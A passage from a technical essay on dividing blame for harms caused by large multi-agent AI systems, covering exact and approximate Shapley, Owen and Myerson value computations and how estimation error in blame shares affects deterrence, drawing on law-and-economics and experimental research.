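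An unbiased variant of KernelSHAP had an average error of 39% in the same test. In another test, Zhou and colleagues looked at training examples whose true shares were at most 1% of the total. The errors on those examples added up to 2% of the total value with random orders and 64% with the unbiased KernelSHAP. In a penalty scheme, such errors would distort the penalties of agents that had done almost nothing.

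Zhou and colleagues leave efficiency out of their conditions because many machine-learning applications don't need it. Their algorithm takes different numbers of samples for different agents, so its shares may not add up to the total harm.

*Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) uses a different standard for dividing goods. It calls an allocation $\alpha$-approximately fair if no agent's Shapley value is more than $\alpha$ times what it receives. This protects agents from receiving too little, whereas a penalty scheme would need to guarantee that no agent pays more than $\alpha$ times its share. In the 1,000-agent example, three or four agents would typically pay at least five times their share after 1,000 sampled orders. Keeping every agent below 1.1 times its share, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.5 million orders.

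## Using the structure of an agent system to reduce the work

An evaluator can use sampling without knowing how the agents' actions led to the harm. If the evaluator knows the rule that links actions to harm, they can sometimes compute exact Shapley values for hundreds of agents. Other shortcuts save work by computing a different quantity, which introduces a bias that more computing doesn't remove.

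### Rules that make exact shares cheap

In a four-agent version of the overdraft example, the agents paid refunds of $4, $3, $2 and $1 from an account that held $5. There would have been no overdraft if agents that paid at least $5 in total had held back. The $1 agent is therefore pivotal only when the agents ahead of it in the order paid exactly $4 in total.

To count such groups, the evaluator keeps a table of the number $N(s,w)$ of groups with $s$ members and total payment $w$. The other agents enter the table one at a time. An agent that paid $a$ either stays out of a group or joins it, so

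$$N_{\text{new}}(s,w) = N_{\text{old}}(s,w) + N_{\text{old}}(s-1,\,w-a).$$

For the $1 agent, the finished table contains one group with a total of $4, the $4 agent alone. The Shapley formula gives groups of one a weight of 1/12, so the $1 agent's share is 1/12. The $4 agent gets 5/12, and the $3 and $2 agents get 1/4 each because their payments are equally useful for reaching $5.

This method is a form of dynamic programming, which builds an answer from a table of answers to smaller problems. Mann and Shapley used an equivalent method in 1962 to compute voting power in the US Electoral College. With 1,000 agents and a shortfall of $25,000, the table has 25 million entries. Filling it and then removing each agent in turn requires about 50 billion additions, which one computer can do in hours. Recording the payments in cents would multiply the work by 100. The method therefore doesn't contradict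 the hardness result for weighted voting games, which depends on amounts with many digits. Rounding the payments makes the table smaller but can change which agents are pivotal.

Exact shares also take less computation when the harm splits into independent parts. Suppose 1,000 agents work in 50 teams of 20, and each team causes a separate loss that depends only on its own members. An agent's marginal contribution then depends only on its teammates, so the evaluator can treat each team as a separate game. The evaluator then has to consider 50 × 2^20 groups, about 52 million, instead of 2^1000, about 10^301. But if one team's mistake made another team's loss worse, this calculation would assign the extra loss to the second team alone.

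Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham proposed a more flexible description in 2005, called marginal contribution nets. It lists rules that each assign a value to every group containing certain agents. The Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, so the evaluator can divide each rule's value separately. Within a rule the agents are interchangeable and split the value equally. For the harm that requires A and at least one of B and C to act, three rules give the harm avoided:

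- +1 if A behaves properly
- +1 if B and C both behave properly
- −1 if all three do, because the other two rules have then counted the same harm twice.

A gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the same shares as the full formula gives. The work grows with the number of rules, which can be very large. The harm that needs six of eleven agents takes 1,024 rules of this kind, although its threshold can be stated in one line.

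A logical circuit can be shorter. In the earlier example, a wrongful refund goes out if A requests it and B or C approves it, or if D overrides the check. The harm is avoided if D holds back and either A holds back, or A acts while B and C both hold back. Every "and" joins parts that share no agents, which makes the circuit decomposable, and every "or" joins alternatives that cannot both be true. The evaluator can then count groups of each size from the bottom up, adding the counts at an "or" and multiplying them at an "and". D is pivotal for five groups of the other agents and gets 7/12 of the blame. A gets 1/4, and B and C get 1/12 each. The calculation takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit, but rewriting an arbitrary rule in this form can make it exponentially longer.

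### Reading the rules from one run

These methods require a written rule, which an evaluator rarely has for language-model agents. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover the rules from a single run. A language model traces each scored item in the final answer back through the messages and identifies the sets of agents whose work was enough to produce it. The method then expands these sets into a list of rules and splits each rule's value equally, as in Ieong and Shoham's scheme.

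On 50 medical questions answered by three agents, this method took 13.7 model calls per question, compared with 95.9 for exact Shapley values. The rank correlation with the exact values was 0.814. The test was favourable because the agents worked on separate subproblems and Jiang and colleagues left out scoring items on which the judging model gave inconsistent judgments.

One recurring error was missing a second route to the same result. This could be serious when assigning blame, because a record of how a harm happened may not show what else would have caused it. If two agents could each have caused the harm alone and the method finds only one route, one agent gets all the blame instead of half.

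### Teams first, members second

If the 50 teams contribute to one shared harm, the evaluator can't treat them as separate games. Guillermo Owen proposed a value in 1977 that uses the teams in another way. It averages an agent's marginal contribution only over orders in which teammates stand next to each other. This divides the blame among the teams and then divides each team's share among its members. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, a comparison of attribution methods for language-model agents, give the formula. In the notation used here, with $m$ teams and $g$ members in agent $i$'s team, it is

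$$\sum_{T,S}\frac{t!\,(m-t-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{s!\,(g-s-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup S)\bigr],$$

where $T$ contains all the members of $t$ other teams and $S$ contains $s$ teammates of agent $i$.

| Calculation for 1,000 agents | Groups to evaluate |
|---|---|
| Plain Shapley value | 10^301 |
| Owen value, 50 teams of 20 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Teams, then members with the other teams held fixed | 1.1 × 10^15 |
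| Ten divisions of ten teams of ten, each level held fixed in turn | 113,664 |

The exact Owen value still takes too long to compute because it combines every set of complete teams with every subset of one more team. Holding the other teams fixed while dividing a team's share removes most of these combinations. With three levels, there are few enough groups that a thousand machines could evaluate them all in under two hours, at one minute per group.

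But the evaluator must choose what the fixed teams do. If any 500 agents are enough to cause the harm and all the other teams act as they did, a team of 20 can't prevent it. No member of that team makes a difference, so the calculation gives no basis for dividing the team's share. The Owen value avoids this arbitrary choice by averaging over every set of other teams.

Even when computed exactly, the Owen value can differ greatly from the Shapley value. Suppose a $660,000 harm required 21 agents to act: agent A in team 1 and all 20 members of team 2. Any one of them could have prevented it, so each has a Shapley share of 1/21, or $31,429. The two-stage method instead assigns half the harm to each team. The other 19 members of team 1 made no difference, so A pays that team's full $330,000. Each member of team 2 pays $16,500, one-twentieth of what A pays, although their actions had the same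 effect as A's.

The Owen and Shapley values agree when the teams' losses are separate, or when all the agents are interchangeable and the teams are the same size. In other cases, the Owen value is defensible if the authority wants to hold teams responsible as units, but it is a biased estimate of the Shapley value.

Grouping agents into teams also does little to reduce the work of sampling. When more good behaviour never brings the harm back, binary search takes about six tests to find the pivotal team and five to find the pivotal member, compared with ten to search through 1,000 individual agents.

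### Groups connected by messages

Another shortcut uses the communication graph, which links agents that can exchange messages. Roger Myerson's 1977 value, as the review *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains, treats a disconnected group as worth only the sum of its connected parts:

$$v_G(S)=\sum_{C} v(C),$$

where $C$ runs over the connected parts of $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game, and the evaluator only has to evaluate connected groups.

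The saving depends on the graph. A chain of 1,000 agents has 500,500 connected groups. If 999 agents communicate only with one orchestrator, every group containing the orchestrator is connected, so the number of groups to evaluate falls by only about half. If every agent can message every other, there is no saving. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) notes that the best exact algorithm at the time visited every connected group, of which there may be exponentially many. It tests three sampling methods and finds that a hybrid of sampling and exact calculation works best.

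The restriction can assign blame to an agent that did nothing to cause the harm. Suppose A and B can each cause a harm alone, and they communicate only through a relay, R. The harm is avoided if A and B both hold back, whatever R does, so the Shapley shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The Myerson value treats A and B as able to act together only when R joins them, so each of the three gets 1/3. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives a general rule for tree-shaped graphs, in which the value of connecting two agents is shared equally among all the agents on the path between them. With ten relays on the path between A and B, A and B would each get 1/12 of the blame and the relays would get the other 10/12.

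This division makes sense if A and B could avoid the harm only by coordinating through the relays. Usually an agent can refrain from causing harm on its own, and then the graph is no reason to change a group's value.

*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the message graph to rule out groups that cannot trade. Its stock-trading system has three analysts, three agents that write market outlooks, and one trader. Messages pass only from analysts to outlook agents to the trader, so a group can trade only if it includes the trader and at least one agent of each other kind. Every other group gets a value of zero without a run, which leaves 49 of the 128 groups to run.

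The method also stores each agent's output for each set of inputs and reuses it. The analysts then need 3 language-model calls, the outlook agents 21 and the trader 49, which reduces the total from 448 to 73. Xia and colleagues report exactly the same shares as the full calculation in every case they tested. Reusing outputs is exact only if an agent always gives the same answer to the same inputs. They set the temperature to zero, but that doesn't guarantee identical answers from a hosted model.

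The method cuts the number of calls by a large percentage, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten analysts, ten outlook agents and one trader, the method would need about 1.06 million calls instead of 22 million.

Lu and colleagues warn that giving a value of zero to groups that can't run also mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. In their tests on a planning benchmark, when an orchestrator was in charge, deleting agents concentrated the Shapley values on a few of them. Replacing an agent's underlying model while keeping its role spread the values much more evenly. A blame game is about what would have happened if an agent had behaved properly, and a system with a careful orchestrator is very different from one with none.

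### Leaving agents out

In a system of a thousand agents, most may have had little to do with the harm. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on dividing responsibility for traffic collisions, proposes two ways to leave such agents out.

One method uses a filter to check, for each vehicle at each moment, whether a single different action would have lowered the probability of a collision by at least a chosen amount, with everyone else acting as they did. Only vehicles with such an action enter the Shapley calculation. If 10 out of 1,000 agents pass, the calculation covers 1,024 groups instead of about 10^301, and the filter's computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

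The filter tests one agent at a time, so it fails when there are surplus causes. With the eleven agents, or with the ring of five and the outsider X, no agent would pass, and a penalty scheme using this filter would charge nobody.

The other method leaves out vehicles more than $k$ links away. Niu and colleagues assume that influence fades with distance, so that each extra link multiplies the largest possible effect of everything farther away by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. They prove that the error in an agent's unnormalised share is then at most a constant times $\gamma^{k+1}$. If $\gamma$ is 1/2, increasing $k$ by three divides this bound by eight. In a chain of 1,000 agents with $k = 3$, each agent's neighbourhood has at most seven members, which can form 128 groups, so computing every agent's share takes at most 128,000 evaluations.

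The assumption is reasonable for cars, since a driver far from a crash usually has little to do with it. It is weaker for AI agents that exchange text. A stolen password still works after ten agents have forwarded it, so the first agent in the chain may matter as much as the last. Agents that share a message board are all close neighbours, so none of them can be ignored. The experiments involve only two or three vehicles, so they don't test either shortcut at scale. The three-vehicle case took 88 seconds on a road divided into eight cells.

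### Predicting outcomes and shares

An evaluator can also train a model on some evaluated groups and use it to predict the results for the rest. Witter and colleagues' regression-adjusted method does this, then uses real evaluations to correct for the model's errors. Without this correction, any systematic error in the predictions carries over into the blame shares.

Lu and colleagues tested the simplest kind of predictor, a language model asked how the team would have done without certain agents. On the planning benchmark, it used about 410,000 tokens, compared with 2.17 million for running the team with those agents removed. Its predictions disagreed with the real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, and a more capable model was not reliably more accurate. Most of the mistakes were predictions of success where the team failed, which understate what the removed agents contributed.

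*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) trains a model to predict the shares instead of using groups. The training data are Shapley values from completed tasks, computed exactly for small teams and sampled for larger ones. After training, each new share requires only one prediction. The system uses these predictions to choose agents for future tasks, where an agent's typical contribution matters. They would be less suitable as a basis for penalties. If the model relies mainly on an agent's past record, an agent that was careful this time would be penalized for earlier carelessness, and one that was unusually careless would be penalized too little.

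The fastest method replaces the rule for the outcome with a smooth formula. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Aumann–Shapley value to 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. The calculation increases all the agents' activity together from zero to its actual level and adds up each agent's effect along the way. One of the paper's formulas measures the attention a topic receives by multiplying the users' average reach, posts and replies received, each on a logarithmic scale, and taking the logarithm of one plus the product. Each user's share is then the average of three fractions: the user's part of the total reach, total posts and total replies. Computing the shares takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for sampled Shapley values of the same formula.

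The method is fast because it uses a formula, so nothing has to be rerun. But a user with many followers who never posted about the topic still gets a positive share. Blame depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the paper states that its shares are not claims about that. The shares equal ordinary Shapley values only for certain formulas, and an all-or-nothing harm would first need a smooth approximation.

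The same study shows why an evaluator can't save work by analysing only the most visible agents. For one topic, the 10% of users with the most followers had 24% of the total share when the calculation included everyone. In samples of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, they had 48%.

### Comparisons with exact values

Most language-model systems that compute Shapley values exactly are very small. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) computes them for three players, which requires evaluating only eight groups. Other papers propose using agents' shares to reward or train them. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), agents estimate their contributions and bargain over the reward, because contributions to long tasks are hard to measure directly. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes turning Shapley values into training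 signals, with negative values for agents that made the result worse.

Four studies compare a cheaper method with exact values:

| Study | Players | Full calculation | Cheaper method | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 3 agents | 95.9 calls per case | 13.7 calls | rank correlation 0.81 |
| Lu and colleagues | 4 to 6 agents | 16 to 64 groups | 5 to 7 groups | rank correlation 0.66 to 0.82 |
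| Xia and colleagues | 7 agents | 448 calls | 73 calls | reported as identical |
| Tang and colleagues | 20 actions | 1,048,576 groups | about 20,000 evaluations | cosine similarity 0.991 to 0.999 |

In Lu and colleagues' row, the method that changes one agent at a time used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that change several together. The agreement in the table is an average, and the rank correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on a benchmark of office tasks where two agents had the same role, because removing either agent alone changed little.

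They also found that Shapley, Owen and Myerson values ranked the agents similarly, with average correlations from 0.76 to 1.0. Part of the Myerson value's agreement was automatic, because in three of the four team structures they used a graph that linked every pair of agents, and on such a graph the Myerson and Shapley values are the same. Similar rankings don't guarantee similar penalties. In the case of A and the 20 members of team 2, A ranks level with or above the others under both the Shapley and Owen values, but its charge is more than ten times as large under the Owen value.

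Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) appear to have published the largest comparison with exact values for language-model agents, in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated economies and financial markets with four agents over five time steps and treated each of the 20 actions as a player. To evaluate a group of actions, they replayed those actions unchanged and replaced the rest with safe ones chosen by experts. This makes a million evaluations practical because the language models don't have to generate new decisions. But an agent then repeats its recorded action even if the event that prompted it never happened.

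With 1,000 samples, the estimates had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.991 with the exact values, where 1 means the shares are in exactly the same proportions. With ten samples, the average was as low as 0.66 for one model. Even a similarity of 0.99 allows a combined error of about 14% of the overall size of the shares, and the relative error for an agent with a small share could be much larger.

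No comparison of this kind has included anywhere near 700 agents, the number that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Researchers could test the less compute-intensive methods with that many agents on simulated harms that follow a known rule, such as an overdraft with payments in whole dollars, because dynamic programming gives the exact shares for comparison.

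## Whether random error in blame shares weakens deterrence

When an authority uses only 1,000 sampled orders to divide a $660,000 harm among 1,000 equally blameworthy agents, more than a third of them pay nothing and some pay several times the $660 they owe. Such arbitrary charges can still deter, because an agent chooses how careful to be before the authority draws its sample, and so can weigh only the average charge each choice leads to.

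Deterrence then depends on the expected penalty difference, which is the average penalty for careless action minus the average penalty for careful action:

$$\Delta = E[\text{penalty} \mid \text{careless}] - E[\text{penalty} \mid \text{careful}].$$

The averages cover everything the agent can't foresee, including what the other agents will do, whether the harm will happen and how far off the evaluator's estimate will be. An agent that cares only about its average payoff acts carefully whenever $\Delta$ exceeds what it would save by being careless.

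In the 1,000-agent example, suppose carelessness means skipping a safety check that costs $400, and the other 999 agents skip it. An agent that does the check is never pivotal, whichever orders the authority draws, so it pays nothing. An agent that skips the check pays $660 on average. Doing the check therefore saves the agent more than the $400 it costs. The average saving would be the same with exact shares or with a single sampled order, even though a single order makes one agent pay the whole $660,000.

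### The argument that unbiased error is harmless

The general claim is that random error doesn't weaken deterrence if the estimates are right on average. It needs five premises:

- The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about the average penalty and not about how widely penalties vary.
- For each action the agent could take, the estimated share equals the true share on average.
- The penalty is proportional to the estimated share.
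- The agent can't influence the error.
- The agent responds to the average penalty and not, for example, to the last penalty it paid.

Let $H$ be the harm, $\phi$ the agent's true share and $e$ the error in the estimate. The penalty is $H(\phi+e)$. Since the error averages zero for careful and careless action alike, the average penalty is $H\phi$ and

$$\Delta = H(\phi_{\text{careless}} - \phi_{\text{careful}}).$$

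The error does not appear in $\Delta$ because its average is zero. If the agent could influence the error, that average might no longer be zero. If the agent disliked risk or reacted to individual penalties, $\Delta$ alone would no longer determine its choice.

Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, makes the same argument about damages in court. A careless driver can foresee roughly how much harm an accident would do on average, but not whom it will injure or how much that person earns. The driver's expected payment is the same whether the court charges every such driver the average harm or pays experts to measure the harm in each case. The experts' work therefore doesn't affect how people drive, and Kaplow regards its cost as a waste. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, state more generally that accuracy can't affect precautions to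 the extent that injurers choose them without knowing how much harm they might cause. This applies to sampling error because no agent can foresee which orders the evaluator will draw.

The premise about averages applies to each agent separately. In the ring example, splitting the $660,000 equally would charge each of the six agents $110,000. That is right on average across the agents, but X's Shapley share is $275,000 and each ring agent's is $77,000. If X knows it holds the administrator's password and would save $200,000 by being careless, the equal split doesn't deter it, although its Shapley share would. Kaplow describes the same problem in court. When injurers can foresee the harm they in particular would cause, charging them the average fails to deter some acts that do more harm than good and deters some that do more good than harm.

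A biased estimate can also leave deterrence intact. If an evaluator overcharges an agent by $500 whether it was careful or careless, the $500 cancels out of $\Delta$. The surcharge could still lead owners to withdraw useful agents, because even a careful agent would pay it. A bias that depends on how the agent behaved changes $\Delta$.

### Fines above a threshold

An authority might fine only agents whose estimated share exceeds a threshold, to avoid collecting hundreds of small charges. The penalty is then no longer proportional to the share, so random error starts to affect deterrence.

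Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the fine is $100,000. The error in the estimates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is about what 500 sampled orders would give for shares of this size. An agent's true share is 0.06 if it is careless and 0.04 if it is careful. With exact shares, it would always pay the fine if careless and never if careful. With the error, it pays 84% of the time if careless and 16% of the time if careful, so $\Delta$ falls from $100,000 to $68,000.

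Legal economists have studied the same two mistakes in criminal courts. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out the standard result, which Ivan Png derived in 1986. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the probability that an innocent person pays the fine $f$, and $\varepsilon_2$ the probability that a guilty one escapes it. A risk-neutral person obeys the law if the gain $g$ from breaking it satisfies

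$$g < (1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)\,f.$$

Both mistakes weaken deterrence equally, because letting the guilty escape lowers the expected fine for breaking the law and fining the innocent reduces the benefit of obeying it. In the threshold example both probabilities are 0.16, which gives the same 68%. Raising the fine to about $147,000 would restore the original $\Delta$.

Fining the innocent weakens deterrence in this formula because a person who commits the crime no longer runs the risk of a mistaken fine. That may not hold when the mistake is about who committed a crime. A thief can still be a suspect in someone else's theft, so he risks being fined for another person's crime whether or not he steals, and that risk doesn't affect his choice. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Henrik Lando's argument that mistakes of identity don't reduce deterrence. In a system of AI agents, an evaluator that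 shifts one agent's blame to another at random makes this kind of mistake, provided that careless and careful agents are equally likely to receive another agent's blame.

Error can also strengthen deterrence. If the agent's share is 0.04 when careless and 0.02 when careful, it never pays a fine under exact shares, so it has no reason to be careful. With the error, it pays a fine 16% of the time if careless and almost never if careful.

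| True share if careless / careful | Exact shares | Standard deviation 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 / 0.04 | $100,000 | $95,000 | $68,000 | $38,000 |
| 0.04 / 0.02 | $0 | $2,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| 0.08 / 0.06 | $0 | $2,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |

The amounts are values of $\Delta$. More accurate estimates strengthen deterrence in the top row and weaken it in the other two, where the threshold doesn't separate careful from careless conduct. An authority that improved its estimates without checking where the threshold was could therefore end up with less careful agents.

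### Choosing a level of care

Most agents have more than two options. An owner can add more tests, more human approvals or tighter permissions, each of which lowers the risk a little further. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analyse this kind of choice. In their model, a party chooses a level of risk $x$ without knowing exactly where the court will set the legal limit. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the party ends up over the limit and $L(x)$ the expected harm to others, which it must then pay in full. Its expected penalty is $F(x)L(x)$. A small increase in risk raises this penalty at the rate

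$$F(x)\,L'(x) + F'(x)\,L(x),$$

where the primes denote rates of increase. The party would have the right incentive if the rate were $L'(x)$, the rate at which the expected harm rises.

Because the party sometimes escapes paying, the first term is too small and encourages too little care. The second term has the opposite effect, because extra care lowers the chance of having to pay anything, so the party gains more from that care than society does.

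To see which effect is larger, suppose the harm is $660,000 and the best level of risk is 5%. Each extra percentage point of risk adds $6,600 to the expected harm. Suppose also that the limit is centred on 5%, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one percentage point. At 5% risk, the party has a one-half chance of paying, so the first term is $3,300 per point. The chance of paying also rises by about 40 percentage points for each extra point of risk, and the expected harm is $33,000, so the second term is about $13,200 per point. The total is 2.5 times the rise in expected harm, so the party takes too much care. The two effects balance when the standard deviation is about four points, and above that the party takes too little care.

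The error here is symmetric around the correct limit, so it is unbiased, but it still distorts the party's choice. Calfee and Craswell note that the marginal effects are the same when the limit is certain but the court measures the party's conduct with random error. Estimated blame shares are closer to this second case.

The distortion depends on the form of the penalty:

| What the party pays | Incentive relative to the rise in harm | Correct multiplier |
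|---|---|---|
| Full expected harm, if over the limit | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Only the harm above the limit, if over it | 0.5 | 2 |
| A fixed $33,000, if over the limit | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm in proportion to the estimated risk, with no limit | 1.0 | 1 |

A common recommendation is to divide the penalty by the probability of paying it, which here means doubling it. That works if the party pays only for the harm above the limit, because the penalty for a slight violation is then almost zero and the second effect disappears. Doubling the other two penalties that depend on the limit would make the overcaution worse.

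The last row shows the advantage of a proportional penalty. Calfee and Craswell describe a related rule under which parties over the limit pay for the additional harm and parties under it receive a payment for the harm they avoided. The penalty rises at the same rate on both sides of the limit, so uncertainty about the limit doesn't affect incentives. But every party has to go through the courts, even those that were careful. A proportional blame scheme has a similar disadvantage because it requires an estimate for every agent, however small its share.

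### Caps, charges cut off at zero and risk aversion

Even a proportional scheme will probably have a maximum and a minimum charge. An owner can't pay more than it has, and an authority may not want to pay agents whose estimated shares are negative. Both limits change the average penalty when the estimates contain error.

Suppose the authority collects each of the 1,000 agents' charges from that agent's deposit and can't take more than the deposit. If error pushes an agent's estimated charge above its deposit, the agent pays only the deposit, and no other agent pays more to make up the difference.

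| Deposit | Average charge, 1,000 orders | Average charge, 384,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $660 | $660 |
| $1,320 | $592 | $660 |
| $660 | $417 | $647 |

With a deposit of $660, the exact penalty would still outweigh a saving of $500, but the penalty based on 1,000 orders no longer does, so greater accuracy is useful in this case.

Cutting off charges at zero weakens deterrence for agents whose true shares are near zero. In the earlier example of a bystander with a true share of zero, an error with a standard deviation of 0.001 led to an average charge of about $264. If the bystander had been careless and had a true share of 0.001, the same cut-off would raise its average charge from $660 to about $715. The cut-off raises the charge for careful action more than the charge for careless action, so $\Delta$ falls from $660 to about $450.

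An authority can reduce both distortions by keeping a running account for each owner and settling it after many incidents. Negative estimates then offset positive ones, and random errors partly cancel. If an agent owes $66,000 in total over 100 incidents, with independent errors and 1,000 sampled orders per incident, the standard deviation of its estimated bill would be about 10% of the amount owed. Capping the total at $66,000 would lower the average payment by about 4%, compared with 37% for capping each incident at $660.

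Even without caps, risk aversion changes how error affects deterrence. A risk-averse owner regards an uncertain penalty as worse than a certain one with the same average, so the effect of error depends on which choice carries more risk. When the authority samples orders, an agent that did the safety check is certain to pay nothing, while one that skipped it faces an average charge of $660 with a standard deviation of about $660. The error then strengthens deterrence by making it riskier to skip the check.

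Threshold fines are different because a careful owner may also have to pay. Rizzolli and Stanca show that mistaken fines then weaken deterrence more than mistaken acquittals do. For example, an owner with $100,000 could gain $20,000 by being careless, but would face a $60,000 fine if found careless. A mistaken fine would leave a careful owner with $40,000 instead of $100,000, while a mistaken acquittal would leave a careless one with $120,000 instead of $60,000. Both errors change the owner's wealth by $60,000, but a risk-averse owner minds the mistaken fine more because it would have less money left. With logarithmic utility, a common way to model risk aversion, an extra percentage point of mistaken fines weakens deterrence about a third more than an extra point of mistaken acquittals. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one values equal gains, would widen the gap.

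If the owner can lower its chance of a mistaken fine by taking more care, risk aversion also adds to the incentive for excessive care. Calfee and Craswell show this for the case where parties over the limit pay for the full harm. The effects of risk aversion should be smaller for a large company whose shareholders hold many other investments, since such a company is close to risk-neutral.

### Whether exact shares would deter properly

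Exact Shapley shares often don't give the right incentive, though comparing estimates with them assumes that they do. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that a team generally can't get all its members to work efficiently by dividing its output among them, if each member's share depends only on total output and the shares always add up to that output. To have the right incentive, each member would need to receive a full dollar for every extra dollar the team produced, but the team has only that one dollar to divide.

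Shapley shares use more information than the rules in Holmström's theorem, because they depend on who did what. But they also add up to exactly the whole harm, which can cause the same shortage of incentive. Suppose a $660,000 harm happens only if all six agents in a system skip a check that costs $150,000. The best outcome is for one agent to do the check, which prevents the harm. If all six skip it, each has a Shapley share of $110,000. An agent would have to spend $150,000 to avoid paying $110,000, so none does the check.

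The degree of responsibility gives a better incentive here. Each agent's degree is 1, so each would pay $660,000 if all six skipped the check. Any of them would rather spend $150,000 on the check. The charges would total $3.96 million, but the authority would not have to collect them if the threat worked. Overcharging makes the penalties effective in this example, so it is not always a fault.

The same is true when there are surplus causes. Suppose the harm occurs if at least six of eleven agents skip a check that costs each agent $80,000. The cheapest way to prevent it is for six agents to do the check, for $480,000 in total. But if all eleven skip it, each has a Shapley share of $60,000, which is less than the check costs, so no agent gains by switching. Charging by degree of responsibility would cost each agent $110,000, so each would prefer to do the check. The charge stays at or above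 $110,000 while six or more agents skip the check, so agents have a reason to switch until only five still skip it.

This works because an agent with a degree of $1/(k+1)$ can prevent the harm together with $k$ others. Charging each of these $k+1$ agents $H/(k+1)$ makes their charges add up to the harm, so in these examples they prefer to be careful exactly when preventing the harm costs less than the harm. Shapley shares spread the same total over all eleven agents, so the six whose care is needed pay only $360,000 between them.

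Errors from a verified search for degrees of responsibility don't average out, though, because they all lower the degree. If the covering method always charges X in the ring $132,000 instead of $165,000, $\Delta$ falls by a fifth even for a risk-neutral agent.

Penalising agents only when they fall below a standard of care can also solve Holmström's problem. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz showed in 1989 that a negligence rule can lead several wrongdoers to take efficient care if all of them can pay, whereas making them share the harm regardless of fault generally can't. Under a negligence rule, an agent that falls short bears the whole loss if everyone else meets the standard. For the six agents, the authority would have to name one that must do the check, and that agent alone would owe $660,000 if it skipped it. The authority would therefore have to work out in advance who should take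 which precaution, and the rule also has the problems of fines that start at a threshold.

In 2013, Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey proposed using Shapley values to divide damages among wrongdoers in tort cases. Their approach mainly aims to divide a loss fairly after it has happened, and a fair division need not give the right incentive beforehand. Calfee and Craswell make a related point about legal systems in which the fraction of the harm a wrongdoer pays for rises with its fault. Depending on how quickly that fraction rises, the wrongdoer may take too much or too little care even if the court makes no errors.

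### Experiments with people

Experiments can test whether people respond to average penalties as the theory assumes. Many use a public goods game, in which each player can keep some money or contribute it to a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money. In some versions, players can pay to reduce the earnings of others who didn't contribute.

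In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni gave players unreliable information about each other's contributions. Players were still very willing to punish, but the errors greatly weakened the effect of punishment on cooperation. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner reported a similar experiment in 2012, with groups of three playing 50 rounds. In the version with errors, a player who had contributed had a 10% chance of being recorded as not contributing. When the records were accurate, stronger punishment raised both contributions and earnings. With the errors, groups earned less under ordinary punishment than with no punishment. Under much stronger punishment, they earned about as much as with no punishment, because the gains from greater cooperation offset the cost of punishing.

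These results are consistent with the argument that unbiased error is harmless. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, the error affected only contributors, so it made contributing less rewarding and reduced $\Delta$. The players also chose the punishments themselves and could retaliate or misjudge the evidence, whereas an authority could apply a fixed formula.

Rizzolli and Stanca's experiments are closer to a penalty scheme. Participants decided whether to steal from another person, and the researchers set the probabilities of punishing an honest participant and of letting a thief go. Both kinds of error substantially weakened deterrence, and punishing the honest weakened it more. When the researchers kept the expected utility gain from stealing the same across conditions, the difference between the two kinds of error disappeared. This suggests that participants responded to the expected consequences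 of their choice, and that a separate aversion to unjust punishment did not affect whether they stole.

Other experiments give less support to the premise that only the average penalty matters. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe studied a game in which players could take money from others and a third party decided whether to punish them on uncertain evidence. The expected probability of punishment strongly influenced the players' decisions, but the size of the penalty did not. Sousa (2010) found that punishment failed to promote cooperation in a public goods game when it was unlikely to take effect. Rizzolli and Stanca describe a theft experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch and Christina Strassmair in which more severe penalties deterred theft as predicted but mild ones did not. The threat of a small penalty may have weakened people's own motives for honesty.

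If owners of AI agents react in the same way, a small penalty after every incident will deter more than a large, rare one with the same average. This would be a reason to prefer 1,000 sampled orders to a single order that makes one agent pay for everything, although both give the same $\Delta$.

When individual shares are hard to estimate, an authority can also penalise a whole group. Duell (2023) tested this in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, using a public goods game where players knew the total contribution exactly but saw only unreliable signals of what each person had contributed. Players could commit in advance to punishing the whole group if cooperation fell short of a target, and this increased cooperation. Holmström's analysis suggests the same remedy, because the total penalty doesn't have to equal the harm. A group penalty requires no blame shares,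 but it punishes careful members along with careless ones.

### How much accuracy is worth buying

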